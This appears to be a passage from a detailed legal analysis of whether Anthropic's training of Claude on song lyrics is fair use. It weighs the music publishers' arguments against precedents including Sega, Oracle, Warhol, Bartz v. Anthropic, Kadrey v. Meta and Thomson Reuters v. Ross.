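#### *Google v. Oracle* (2021)

Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write apps for Android phones. It copied about 11,500 lines of Java code, which listed and organized the commands programmers used, and wrote its own code to carry out the commands. The Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use. Google had taken what programmers needed to use their skills on a new platform, and the Court considered a new platform for other people's creativity "consistent with that creative 'progress'" that copyright is meant to promote.

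The professors compare Claude to Android because Anthropic also built a general platform on which other people make things. The comparison works at that general level, and it draws on a Supreme Court decision. But of the three cases, *Oracle* involved the copying least like Anthropic's. The lines Google copied were functional, and the Court said they were further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, let alone songs. They made up less than half a percent of the Java code at issue, whereas Anthropic allegedly took whole lyrics. Google's copying also wasn't intermediate, since the lines stayed in the finished product.

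#### What about creative works?

*Sega* and *Oracle* are both about software, and a publisher can reasonably say that rules for software shouldn't govern songs. Two further decisions of the California appeals court partly answer this objection. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), search companies copied whole photographs and displayed them as thumbnails in image-search results. Although photographs are creative and the search companies were businesses, the court found the thumbnails fair because they helped people find pictures, while the originals were for looking at. Anthropic's slogan about new ideas that the law "allows" and "encourages" comes from *Perfect 10*.

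The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which another appeals court approved a plagiarism detector that stored students' entire papers. The software stored the papers to compare them with one another, which didn't replace anyone's reading of them.

Together, these rulings are fairly solid support for the view that a company may copy entire creative works commercially and without permission if it uses the copies for a different purpose than the originals serve and doesn't distribute them to the public as substitutes. It is much less clear whether Anthropic meets the second condition than whether it meets the first. None of the rulings involved a tool that could both generate new works in the same genre and reproduce the old ones.

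### The professors' argument from scaling

Professor Edward Lee (not the judge) and Tushnet make their own argument that training Claude on so much text had a specific scientific purpose, which they call scaling. Scaling means making a model better by giving it more text, more computing power and more parameters (its internal numbers).

In Anthropic's account, researchers failed for decades to build useful AI, and funding dried up twice. Some tried to program rules by hand. Others drew a lot of scorn for building neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. From around 2009, the neural-network researchers began to find that their systems improved when they made everything bigger.

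In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls along a power law as the amount of training text grows. If nothing else limits the model, error is proportional to *D*^(−0.095), where *D* is the amount of text. Doubling the text multiplies the error by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.94, so each doubling removes about 6% of the remaining error. Ten doublings cut the error roughly in half. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and gave sworn evidence for it in *Bartz* about how Claude works.

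Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refined the result in 2022. They trained 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and concluded that developers were then training their models on too little text. They found that a developer who doubles a model's size should also roughly double its training text to get the most from a given amount of computing.

The professors conclude that Anthropic copied text in order to scale, and that this purpose is highly transformative. They add that a company can't scale if it has to license everything, and quote a 2021 article in which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey saw "no plausible option" for licensing all the works involved. Lemley later represented Anthropic in *Bartz*.

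This argument gives Anthropic a more precise purpose for training than "understanding language." It also explains why the company took whatever text it could find, which makes the claim that lyrics were a byproduct more believable.

But scaling is a method, so saying that Anthropic copied lyrics in order to scale doesn't explain what the resulting model is for. The training was probably transformative if Claude's purpose is sufficiently different from a songwriter's, and scaling laws have no bearing on whether it is. The power law also concerns the *amount* of text, so it gives no particular reason to use lyrics. Anthropic would have to show separately that it could not reasonably have left them out.

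Lee and Tushnet argue more convincingly against the publishers' claim that a machine's output does not serve copyright's goals because no human wrote it. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights "to promote the progress of science", and the Supreme Court has read this to cover the spread of knowledge as well as the creation of new works. Much of what people do with Claude serves one of these purposes. People who write with Claude's help may also be authors. The appeals court decision that the publishers cite, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), denied copyright to a picture for which the applicant claimed no human author, and did not decide how much a person must contribute.

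### Selling Claude

Anthropic sells access to Claude, and judges consider commercial use under the first fair-use factor. In its *Bartz* brief, Anthropic said that it began with pure research and moved into commercial products between late 2022 and early 2023, releasing the first Claude in March 2023. It said it sells models alongside its safety research because a safe model that nobody uses can't fully demonstrate what safe AI can do.

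This may well be why Anthropic has products, but it is a weak legal answer. Courts ask whether the copier stands to profit from the work without paying the usual price, and a company with good motives can also do that. The professors don't help Anthropic on this point either, because their evidence of Claude's usefulness is a news article about its soaring popularity with paying consumers.

Anthropic has a better answer in the rulings it relies on, since Accolade, Connectix and Google were all commercial companies. The *Sega* court gave Accolade's commercial motive very little weight because the immediate purpose of the copying was to study how the console worked, and sales came later. Anthropic can describe training the same way, by saying that the immediate purpose is to learn how language works and that sales come once the model exists. *Campbell*'s rule on commercial use also supports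 this argument.

Commercial purpose probably won't decide the first factor against Anthropic if Judge Lee accepts its account of what training is for. If she accepts only part of that account, she might find that Claude's purpose partly overlaps with the songwriters', and then Anthropic's billions in revenue would count against it much more.

### Is training like reading?

The comparison with a human reader is the most appealing part of Anthropic's argument, and the easiest to attack.

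Reading a work doesn't make a copy in the legal sense. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, and courts don't treat a person's memory as one. (Someone who reads lyrics online does technically make a temporary copy, because their computer stores the page for a while, but nobody sues over this.) Anthropic needs a fair-use defense that a reader doesn't, because preparing text for training involves copying it repeatedly. According to the law firm Finnegan, Judge Alsup also assumed in *Bartz*, for the purposes of the motion, that each finished model retained "compressed" copies of the books.

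Anthropic can concede that it copied the lyrics. Fair use only comes up when there is a copy, so the existence of one can't by itself defeat the defense. On this view, the comparison is about what the copies were for. Accolade's engineers also had to copy the code to read it, and the court found that copying to be fair use.

The US Copyright Office raised a better version of the objection in a 2025 report on AI training, arguing that learning doesn't excuse all copying by humans either. A student can't justify photocopying every book in the library by saying it's for education. Anthropic might answer that, unlike the student, it wasn't avoiding paying for a book, because it learned from web pages that anyone could open for free. That reply is reasonable for pages put up by a licensed lyrics service, but weaker for unauthorized pages, because the publishers never agreed to let anyone read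 them.

The second problem is scale. A songwriter who has absorbed a thousand songs might write a few dozen a year and can only work in one place at a time, while Claude serves millions of users at once. At the hearing, Oppenheim cited requests for new lyrics that come to about 650 a day. Copyright law has never had to restrict what people learn from songs, in part because people work slowly, forget much of what they learn, and eventually die.

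Anthropic can reply that scale increases the benefits as well as the harms, and that Google's book search also served millions of people. It can also argue that competition from Claude belongs under the fourth factor, and that considering it under the first as well would count it twice. The fourth-factor reply is the better one, but Anthropic would still have to answer the competition argument under that factor. The judges in the two 2025 book cases disagreed about that argument. Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Chhabria rejected the comparison because of the scale.

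Another difficulty is that the law isn't especially lenient with human learners. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had infringed "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons, when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". The judge accepted that Harrison hadn't meant to copy the song. He had absorbed it and reproduced its melody without noticing. ABKCO, one of the publishers now suing Anthropic, later bought the rights to "He's So Fine" and carried on the case against him. A defense that compares Claude's learning to a person's therefore has to accept that Claude, like Harrison, can infringe by reproducing what it has learned.

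Harrison was liable for the song he wrote, not for having listened to the Chiffons. For its argument about training, Anthropic needs the analogy to show only that learning and reciting are different acts, and that reciting can be wrong without making the learning wrong.

Anthropic can argue that training is transformative without comparing it to human reading. The courts in *Sega*, *Authors Guild* and *Oracle* asked what the copier did with the copies and what the public got out of it, and none relied on a resemblance between the copier's technology and a human mind. The Copyright Act itself leaves style and themes free for anyone to use, and that rule covers a machine's output as well as a person's. If Judge Lee rejects the comparison with reading, Anthropic can still point to a different purpose, a general-purpose product and a binding precedent on intermediate copying. But it would lose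 the suggestion that training is so ordinary that nobody should need permission for it, and it would have to justify the act of copying works that are short, creative and easy to memorize.

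## The publishers' case that lyrics were copied to supply lyrics

On the first factor, the publishers mainly argue that Anthropic has described the wrong use. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers predicted that Anthropic would defend AI training in general, and replied that this "is not what is at issue here". They want Judge Lee to consider only what Anthropic did with their lyrics. In their view, Anthropic copied the lyrics so that Claude could supply the same lyrics, altered versions of them, and new lyrics that compete with them. They argue that this purpose isn't new because songwriters and their publishers already supply all of these.

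The publishers take this approach from *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court called for an analysis of "the specific 'use'" that the copyright owner complains about. The Court also warned that copying isn't fair just because it is useful to somebody, as most copying is. That warning is a difficulty for Anthropic, whose motion relies heavily on progress in science, business and education.

But the approach is harder to apply to training than the publishers suggest. The Warhol Foundation had used Warhol's pictures in several separate ways, so the Court could judge one magazine license on its own. Anthropic trained on the lyrics along with everything else, and that training produced a model that can both write code and recite songs. *Warhol* gives little guidance on identifying the purpose of one act with thousands of results, so the publishers need evidence that ties their lyrics to some of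 those results and not to others.

### Anthropic's internal records

The publishers say that Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics "precisely so the model could respond to queries for those lyrics", and that Anthropic's own records prove it.

The most concrete evidence concerns finetuning, the stage at which developers shape how a model answers requests. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers found that a finetuning dataset Anthropic had made public included prompts asking for the lyrics to songs at issue in the case. They allege that Anthropic's human reviewers "chose" replies with accurate lyrics and rejected those with inaccurate ones.

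Choices like these can change what a model does. A reviewer typically sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model to give each reply a score *r*, so that the predicted chance of a reviewer preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If an accurate lyric scores two points more than a garbled one, the predicted chance that a reviewer will prefer it is about 88%. The developers then adjust the main model to produce replies that score well. If reviewers keep choosing accurate lyrics, this training pushes the model toward reciting them.

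The dataset, in which people asked for lyrics and reviewers rewarded correct answers, is better evidence of purpose than the memo about how much models memorize, because memorization can happen by accident. But reviewers will prefer a correct answer to a garbled one on any subject, so their choices may show only a preference for accuracy. The dataset is apparently a collection of roughly 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, and a few dozen requests for lyrics among them would reveal little about the company's plans. The publishers would have a much stronger argument if Anthropic had told reviewers to mark down replies that refused to give lyrics.

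The publishers also rely on testimony from Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, that certain content is "worth memorizing". Music Business Worldwide doesn't specify which content he meant. The testimony may be the most damaging evidence in the case if he meant song lyrics, but it's nearly worthless if he meant something like the Gettysburg Address or the boiling point of water.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a deposition that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". This admission helps the publishers on verbatim output, although a chief executive's view of the law doesn't bind a judge. But it is evidence against their claim that Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics, since a company whose chief executive thinks reciting lyrics is illegal is less likely to have built a product for that purpose. That evidence isn't strong,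 because Amodei gave the deposition after the publishers had sued, when an executive would be expected to say this.

The two sides also disagree about when Anthropic started trying to prevent recitation. The publishers say that it added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' summary of Anthropic's April motion. If Anthropic released Claude with nothing to stop it reciting lyrics, it would have more trouble calling recitation a defect. The dispute could stop either side from winning without a trial, if Judge Lee thinks it matters.

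She has seen more of the records than the public has. The publishers filed their March motion with redactions, and a fuller public version followed on 22 September. PayAuthors doesn't identify which passages the new version restored or which remain redacted, and its summary quotes no testimony except Amodei's. So the publicly reported evidence of purpose is still mostly short quotations without their context, selected by the publishers, whose case they support.

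The publishers' reliance on these records is also in some tension with their use of *Warhol*. They quote the case for the rule that the test is objective and doesn't depend on the copier's stated intent, and use it to dismiss Anthropic's claim that it wanted to teach a neural network how language works. They can't consistently rely on proof that Anthropic privately intended something else. The finetuning data largely avoids this problem because it is evidence of what Anthropic did, but Mann's remark avoids it only if Anthropic acted on the remark.

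### Copies, remixes and a jingle

The publishers' argument about shared purpose is strongest for verbatim output. Someone who wants to sing along to a song gets the same words from Claude as from a licensed lyrics site. The publishers call such output a "one-for-one substitute", which is a fair description.

The publishers can also cite a binding decision about lyrics, *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008). Leadsinger sold karaoke microphones that displayed lyrics on a television screen, and it asked a court to declare that it didn't need music publishers' permission to display them. The Ninth Circuit held that the display was not fair use. Anthropic can respond that Claude does many other things, while a karaoke machine has little use for lyrics beyond displaying them. The decision therefore helps the publishers more on whether Claude may display lyrics than on whether Anthropic could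 train on them.

For remixes, the publishers again cite *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court said that the first factor would not favor a commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain" just because the remix added new expression or had a different aesthetic. The publishers argue that Claude's mash-ups and garbled lyrics are unlicensed commercial remixes. This argument works for output that simply splices songs together, but it can't cover every altered lyric. Some might be parodies, and Law360 reported that Judge Lee has said mash-ups might be fair use.

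The publishers' argument about new lyrics is more ambitious. In their example, an advertiser that needs words for a jingle asks Claude instead of paying a commercial songwriter whose lyrics are in Claude's training data.

The publishers, citing *Warhol*, say that machine-written lyrics serve the same purpose as human ones and can replace them. Suppose Claude writes eight lines for a breakfast cereal advertisement in a few seconds. The advertiser has someone sing them, and the songwriter doesn't get the job. The publishers give a similar example from streaming, in which a song with machine-written words takes a place on a Spotify playlist that a human songwriter's song might have had.

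Warhol's portrait contained Goldsmith's photograph, but the jingle might not contain any of the songwriter's lines. Anthropic copied the lyrics during training, and the competition came later, from a jingle whose words nobody owns. For the example to work, Judge Lee has to assess the purpose of that copying by the purpose of the non-infringing jingle.

*Sega v. Accolade* makes the publishers' argument difficult, because the appeals court excused copying that led to games competing directly with Sega's. The publishers respond that courts must closely scrutinize older fair-use decisions in light of *Warhol*. Judge Lee can do that up to a point, but as a trial judge in California, she has to follow the appeals court's precedents unless a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with them. It's hard to see how *Warhol* overrules *Sega*, because *Warhol* was about a picture that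 a magazine printed, not about copies made while creating something else.

The publishers could distinguish *Sega* instead. Accolade copied code to find out how a console worked, and then its own programmers wrote the games. Anthropic uses songwriters' finished work to teach Claude songwriting itself. This is a real difference, and a judge who feels the jingle is unfair will probably rely on it. But copyright doesn't protect the craft of writing a catchy line, so the publishers would still have to explain why Anthropic may not copy lyrics to teach Claude something songwriters don't own.

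### The missing link to code and medicine

Anthropic's main evidence of a different purpose is Claude's work outside music. The publishers reply that nothing in the court record connects their lyrics to that work. They say Anthropic has no basis for claiming that lyrics enabled Claude to write code, solve an equation or interpret a radiology image.

In August the publishers wrote that Anthropic couldn't argue "with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie" and "What a Wonderful World" so that Claude could help researchers test drugs or get lead cables out of Lake Tahoe. They added that AI "is not alchemy", as quoted in MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026).

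In response, Anthropic told the court in September that any individual piece of text has only a marginal effect on a large language model, and that "what matters is having a large and diverse set of materials", according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

Both sides are partly right. If the works in suit, with all their duplicates, made up 0.003% of the training text, then under Kaplan's scaling law, removing them would raise the model's error by about 0.0003%, too little for anyone to notice in the code Claude writes. This rough estimate leaves out any special value lyrics might have, because the law treats all text alike. But Claude would also lose most of its ability to recite the 499 songs.

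The publishers' argument is strongest when it focuses on a single song. Copying "American Pie" has too small an effect on Claude's medical knowledge to detect, but it greatly increases Claude's ability to supply the song's lyrics. If a judge has to identify the purpose of copying that particular song, supplying its lyrics is a reasonable candidate.

Comparison with the older rulings also helps the publishers. Google scanned each book so people could search it, and Accolade copied Sega's code because the code contained the information Accolade needed. Both companies could explain what they got from each work they copied, which Anthropic has trouble doing.

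However, almost all training would fail the same test. Anthropic's training text contains about 33,000 slices of 0.003% each, and each looks equally dispensable on its own, but if all of them were removed there would be no Claude. Since the slices together produce a very useful model, a test under which no slice has a useful purpose is probably the wrong test. Anthropic can fairly say that the purpose of each copy was to be part of the whole.

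Anthropic could have tested whether lyrics help a model with other tasks by training two small models, one with lyrics and one without, and comparing their performance. Since Anthropic has the burden of proof, the lack of such evidence hurts it more than the publishers. But the publishers also went too far in August, when they argued that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics, according to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*, a newsletter from the law firm McKool Smith. That can't be literally true, because lyrics contain slang, idioms and cultural references, and a model that has read them should be better at explaining what an English speaker means by "the day the music died". The benefit could easily be small, though, or available from other text.

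### Human authors and the aims of copyright

Before they reach the four factors, the publishers argue from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a financial reason to write. They say Claude doesn't need one and "just assembles imitations of human expression based on statistical correlations", in seconds and on a vast scale. They argue that copying human lyrics for free to produce these imitations weakens people's reason to write more, so it can't be the kind of copying that fair use exists to protect.

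The publishers support this with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a copyright in a picture and listed his machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed. The court relied mainly on the text of the Copyright Act, which makes little sense for an author that isn't a person. For example, the length of a copyright usually depends on when the author dies, and a machine has no comparable lifespan and no heirs. The publishers also cite a 2016 ruling from Judge Lee's court that a monkey couldn't hold the copyright in a selfie.

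*Thaler* establishes that a machine can't own a copyright or be an author, but not that copying to make a machine is unfair. Courts have excused copying for search indexes and thumbnails without asking whether anyone could claim authorship of the results.

The publishers rely on the list of purposes in section 107, such as criticism, teaching and research, which they say "all necessarily contemplate different types of human creativity". But when they quote the list, they leave out the parenthesis after "teaching", which expressly covers "multiple copies for classroom use". A teacher who photocopies a poem 30 times isn't being creative, but Congress thought such copying could be fair.

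The lack of copyright in machine-written lyrics also makes Claude a slightly worse substitute for a songwriter than the publishers suggest. If nobody owns the cereal jingle's words, a rival company may be free to use them. An advertiser who cares about that has a reason to hire a songwriter, or to rewrite Claude's draft until a person is the author of the result.

Human authorship probably matters most for distinguishing *Sega*. The appeals court excused Accolade partly because its copying led to new games written by people. A judge could reasonably be less generous when much of what the copying produces was not written by a person. Anthropic replies, as its April motion put it, that copyright exists mainly to serve the public, and that people who get help from Claude with their code or business letters are members of the public whether or not anyone can copyright the result.

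Everyone agrees that copyright should encourage new work and that the public should benefit from it, but an aim this general shouldn't decide the case by itself. Section 107 says that the factors to consider "shall include" the four it lists, which leaves room for others, and in *Campbell* the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the factors together in light of copyright's purposes. The aim therefore affects how much each factor counts, but it can't replace the factors because it supports both sides.

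The publishers' argument about incentives also depends partly on facts. Some people may plausibly write fewer songs if machines take the paying work, but songwriters also write for other reasons, and some may write more with Claude's help. The fourth fair-use factor, market effect, already requires evidence of how much Claude changes what songwriters earn. A judge who accepted the incentive argument as a matter of principle would let the publishers skip that evidence.

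### Commercial purpose

The publishers repeatedly stress that Anthropic is a for-profit company. According to Music Business Worldwide, they describe it as worth at least $380 billion, with annualized revenue approaching $14 billion as of March.

The publishers have a good legal reason for this, because under *Warhol* commercial use weighs most heavily against fair use when the purposes overlap. If they can persuade Judge Lee that the purposes overlap heavily, Anthropic's sales supply much of the rest of their argument, and they don't have to prove that Claude exists only to supply lyrics. *Warhol* leaves room for some other justification, but the publishers say Anthropic has none, since by its own account it had no particular need for their lyrics.

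The publishers also argue that copying by a rich company discourages creation more than copying by someone with no assets. This argument is weaker, because a songwriter who loses a $500 fee loses the same amount whoever failed to pay it. Anthropic's wealth means it could afford a license, but a small company can also profit from a song without paying for it.

The publishers also can't fairly define the use narrowly when they argue about its purpose and broadly when they count Anthropic's revenue. They tell Judge Lee to ignore Claude's coding and business work when she decides what the copying was for, but the $14 billion includes what customers pay for that work. If the relevant use is only lyrics, then the relevant revenue is only what Anthropic earns from lyrics, which is presumably a tiny part of the total. The use would still be commercial, since the license in *Warhol* brought in just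 $10,000 and that was enough.

### "Not a referendum on AI technology"

The publishers say their case "is not a referendum on AI technology". They say they embrace lawfully made AI and have licensed their works to several AI companies. They quote Judge Chhabria, who wrote in *Kadrey* that it was "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI. They say Anthropic can either pay for a license or stop training on their lyrics.

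The publishers limit their case to the lyrics of 499 songs partly to reassure the judge, who may hesitate to rule against a technology that over a billion people use. Losing those songs would hardly harm it. The limit also supports the publishers' first-factor argument, because it gives Anthropic less opportunity to discuss the technology's uses in medicine.

The publishers are right that a loss for Anthropic wouldn't end AI, and the damages in this suit are small by the company's standards. But their reasoning would be hard to confine to songs. A poet could say that Anthropic copied poems to supply poems, and a cookbook author could say the same about recipes. Neither they nor anyone else could trace their work to Claude's skill in medicine. Programmers could make the same complaint about their code, which would be a much bigger problem for Anthropic because coding is one of the main things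 people pay to use Claude for.

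## Whether the 2025 rulings on books extend to lyrics

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled two days apart, in suits brought by book authors, that training a language model on books was fair use. Both sat in the same federal district as Judge Lee, but one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another. She can follow the two rulings, find that the lyrics case differs from them, or decide that they were wrong. The publishers argue partly that their case differs and partly that the rulings were wrong.

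### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 over nine books. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how the company wanted "all the books in the world" and was willing to use pirated copies. In early 2021 Benjamin Mann, the co-founder whose testimony about content "worth memorizing" the publishers now cite, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. He then took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in 2022 Anthropic added at least two million from another pirate library. In 2024 the company switched to buying print books, often used, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

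Anthropic planned to keep its collection of scanned and pirated books forever, and its engineers picked subsets of it for training. Alsup ruled on each use separately. He found that training on the books was fair, and that scanning the purchased books was fair because each digital copy replaced a paper one. He ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's fair-use index entry for the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, lists the outcome as a "Mixed Result". *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the deal in July 2026.

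Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative". He thought a model learning from old texts to write new ones was much like a person doing so. He wrote that an author can charge a reader for getting hold of a book, but that charging again each time the reader remembers it or draws on it would be "unthinkable". The authors objected that the models had absorbed their creative expression and not just their grammar. Alsup answered that someone who memorized the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles wouldn't infringe copyright.

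He reached this conclusion while accepting much of the plaintiffs' account. He assumed that the trained models had memorized books almost word for word and could have recited them. He accepted that Anthropic had picked books like theirs for the quality of the writing, because its customers wanted Claude to write well too. He also acknowledged that Claude could help weaker writers produce competing books.

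### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed licenses with publishers, then downloaded the books from pirate libraries instead.

PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the training highly transformative and said that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. Meta took books, which people read for entertainment or education, and used them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Chhabria's reasoning here depends less than Alsup's on likening a model to a reader, and more on what people can do with the finished product. The difference could matter for lyrics, because a judge who follows Alsup will ask whether Claude learned from the songs, while a judge who follows Chhabria will ask what Claude is for, and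 the publishers say its uses include supplying lyrics.

The plaintiffs' evidence of harm in *Kadrey* fell short, and Chhabria wrote that his decision "stands only for the proposition that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to build a record for the right one. Since the case wasn't a class action, the ruling covered only the thirteen authors who sued. Anthropic can quote *Kadrey* on the first factor, but the opinion also weakens its position, because Chhabria expected that training without permission would often be illegal once copyright owners brought proper evidence.

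### Where the two judges parted over piracy

Alsup wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses it for something transformative and then deletes it. He said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books it never used for training. Chhabria thought a court had to judge a download by its ultimate purpose, which for Meta was training. He rejected the argument that taking books from pirate sites defeated Meta's defense, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* explains.

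The rulings differ partly because of their facts, since it is easier to rule against a company that keeps everything forever than against one that downloads books to train on them. But Alsup's broader statement is incompatible with Chhabria's approach.

The disagreement matters less for the 499 songs than for the publishers' larger suit, which includes the torrenting allegations. In Judge Lee's case, the lyrics came from web pages and datasets built from them, and some of the pages were unlicensed. Alsup's order offers some support to each side. He distinguished *Perfect 10*, the image-search case, because the search engine had picked up pirated pictures only incidentally while indexing the whole web. Collecting some unlicensed lyrics pages while crawling the web looks more like that than like downloading LibGen.

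Alsup read *Sega v. Accolade* more narrowly than Anthropic wanted. He noted that Accolade had bought the game cartridges it copied, and that the appeals court never meant to excuse even the first copy as an intermediate step. If Judge Lee agrees, Anthropic's best precedent will support its defense of the copies it made during training more than its defense of the copies it made when it first saved the pages. Anthropic could answer that there was nothing to buy, but that argument helps it only with the licensed pages.

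### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

A third ruling, from Delaware in February 2025, went against the company that did the training, and a federal appeals court has upheld it.

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, sells access to court opinions. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each legal point in an opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how Ross trained it. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one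 that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

Ross's product never showed anyone a headnote. It returned only the words of judges, which nobody owns.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, held in 2025 that Ross's copying of 2,243 headnotes was infringement and not fair use. He found that the first and fourth fair-use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, favored Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other two. Two years earlier he had mostly declined to decide the case without a trial. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes the 2025 decision as the first in which a US court reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data.

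The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross set out to compete directly with Westlaw, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some law firms. It argued that training a system on the headnotes was different from republishing them. The court said the training step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

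The decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross helps the music publishers because Ross lost even though its output contained none of Thomson Reuters's writing. If the same reasoning applied to Claude, the publishers could win on training even if they lost every argument about recited lyrics. The decision also undercuts any suggestion that training is transformative in itself.

The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it created no new text, and Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's decision on that ground. He thought Claude was closer to a hypothetical tool that reads legal documents and writes new legal prose, and he cited a 2014 New York decision as having found fair use "on facts much like those". The comparison is weak because the New York case was about databases that let lawyers search old briefs, not software that writes new ones.

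Being generative does not by itself distinguish Claude much from Ross's product. A model trained only on songs that only wrote songs would also be generative, and it would compete with songwriters at least as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. Breadth is a better distinction, because Ross's product had one function, which Westlaw already performed, while Claude has thousands of uses, and writing or reciting lyrics is a small part of them. Ross also chose the headnotes because they suited its exact purpose, whereas Anthropic says it collected lyrics along with the rest of the web. *Ross* is therefore a strong precedent for the publishers if Judge Lee looks only at what Claude does with lyrics, but a fairly weak one if she looks at the whole product.

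*Ross* also isn't easy to reconcile with *Sega*, which binds Judge Lee. Bibas distinguished *Sega* because it concerned functional computer code, and Lee could do the same in a case about songs.

Reactions to the Third Circuit's decision were predictably divided. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which favors broad access to written works, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it. That may be a fair criticism of protecting a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it doesn't help Anthropic, because there are many ways to write a breakup song. Copyright lawyers expected other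 courts to test the decision's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. All four fair-use briefs before Judge Lee predate the Third Circuit's decision.

### The publishers' grounds for a different result

The publishers argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* shouldn't decide their case because nobody showed infringing output in those cases, the two judges looked at training text in general, and the judges gave too little weight to commercial purpose. Only the output argument is mainly about facts.

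#### Claude's output

The publishers' *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) covers Claude's output as well as its training, whereas the authors who sued in *Bartz* made no claim about output. Judge Alsup noted the absence of such a claim at least six times, and wrote that if users had seen infringing output, the "Authors would have a different case".

The absence of infringing output also directly supported Alsup's reasoning. He described software between the model and its users that kept infringing text from reaching them, and he compared it to Google's limits on snippets in its book search. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* describes the publishers' claim that Anthropic's records show Claude giving lyrics to users. If the publishers are right, the comparison fails for lyrics, at least for the period when the guardrails weren't working.

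The evidence of memorization was already in the *Bartz* record, including the line about models that "memorize A LOT", which the publishers quote from an internal memo. Alsup quoted that line and still found the training transformative, but he had no evidence that memorized text reached users.

In *Kadrey* the judge had evidence about output, and it favored Meta. Experts used prompts designed to extract the authors' books from Llama and got no more than about 50 words from any of them. Fifty words is less than 0.1% of a 90,000-word novel but a quarter of a 200-word lyric, so a model that leaked no more than Llama did could still pose a legal problem with songs. The publishers say that Claude gave them all or nearly all of the words.

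The publishers also assert more rights than the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, who told the court they were relying only on the right to reproduce their books, not the right to adapt them. Alsup therefore never had to consider anything like a mash-up of two songs.

Anthropic replies that output is a separate use from training. On that view, Alsup's "different case" is a case about output, and his ruling on training still applies in full. His next sentence supports this reading, since he said there that the authors could bring such a case if Claude's output ever became infringing. But he also relied on the lack of infringing output to explain why the training itself was fair, which would have been unnecessary if output were irrelevant.

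This distinction should prevent Anthropic from relying on *Bartz* alone. It clearly matters to the claim about output. It may also make the training less transformative, depending on how closely Judge Lee connects the training to the output.

#### Training text in general

The publishers' second objection, based on their reading of *Warhol*, is that Alsup and Chhabria should have asked what training did with the plaintiffs' works rather than what it does with text in general.

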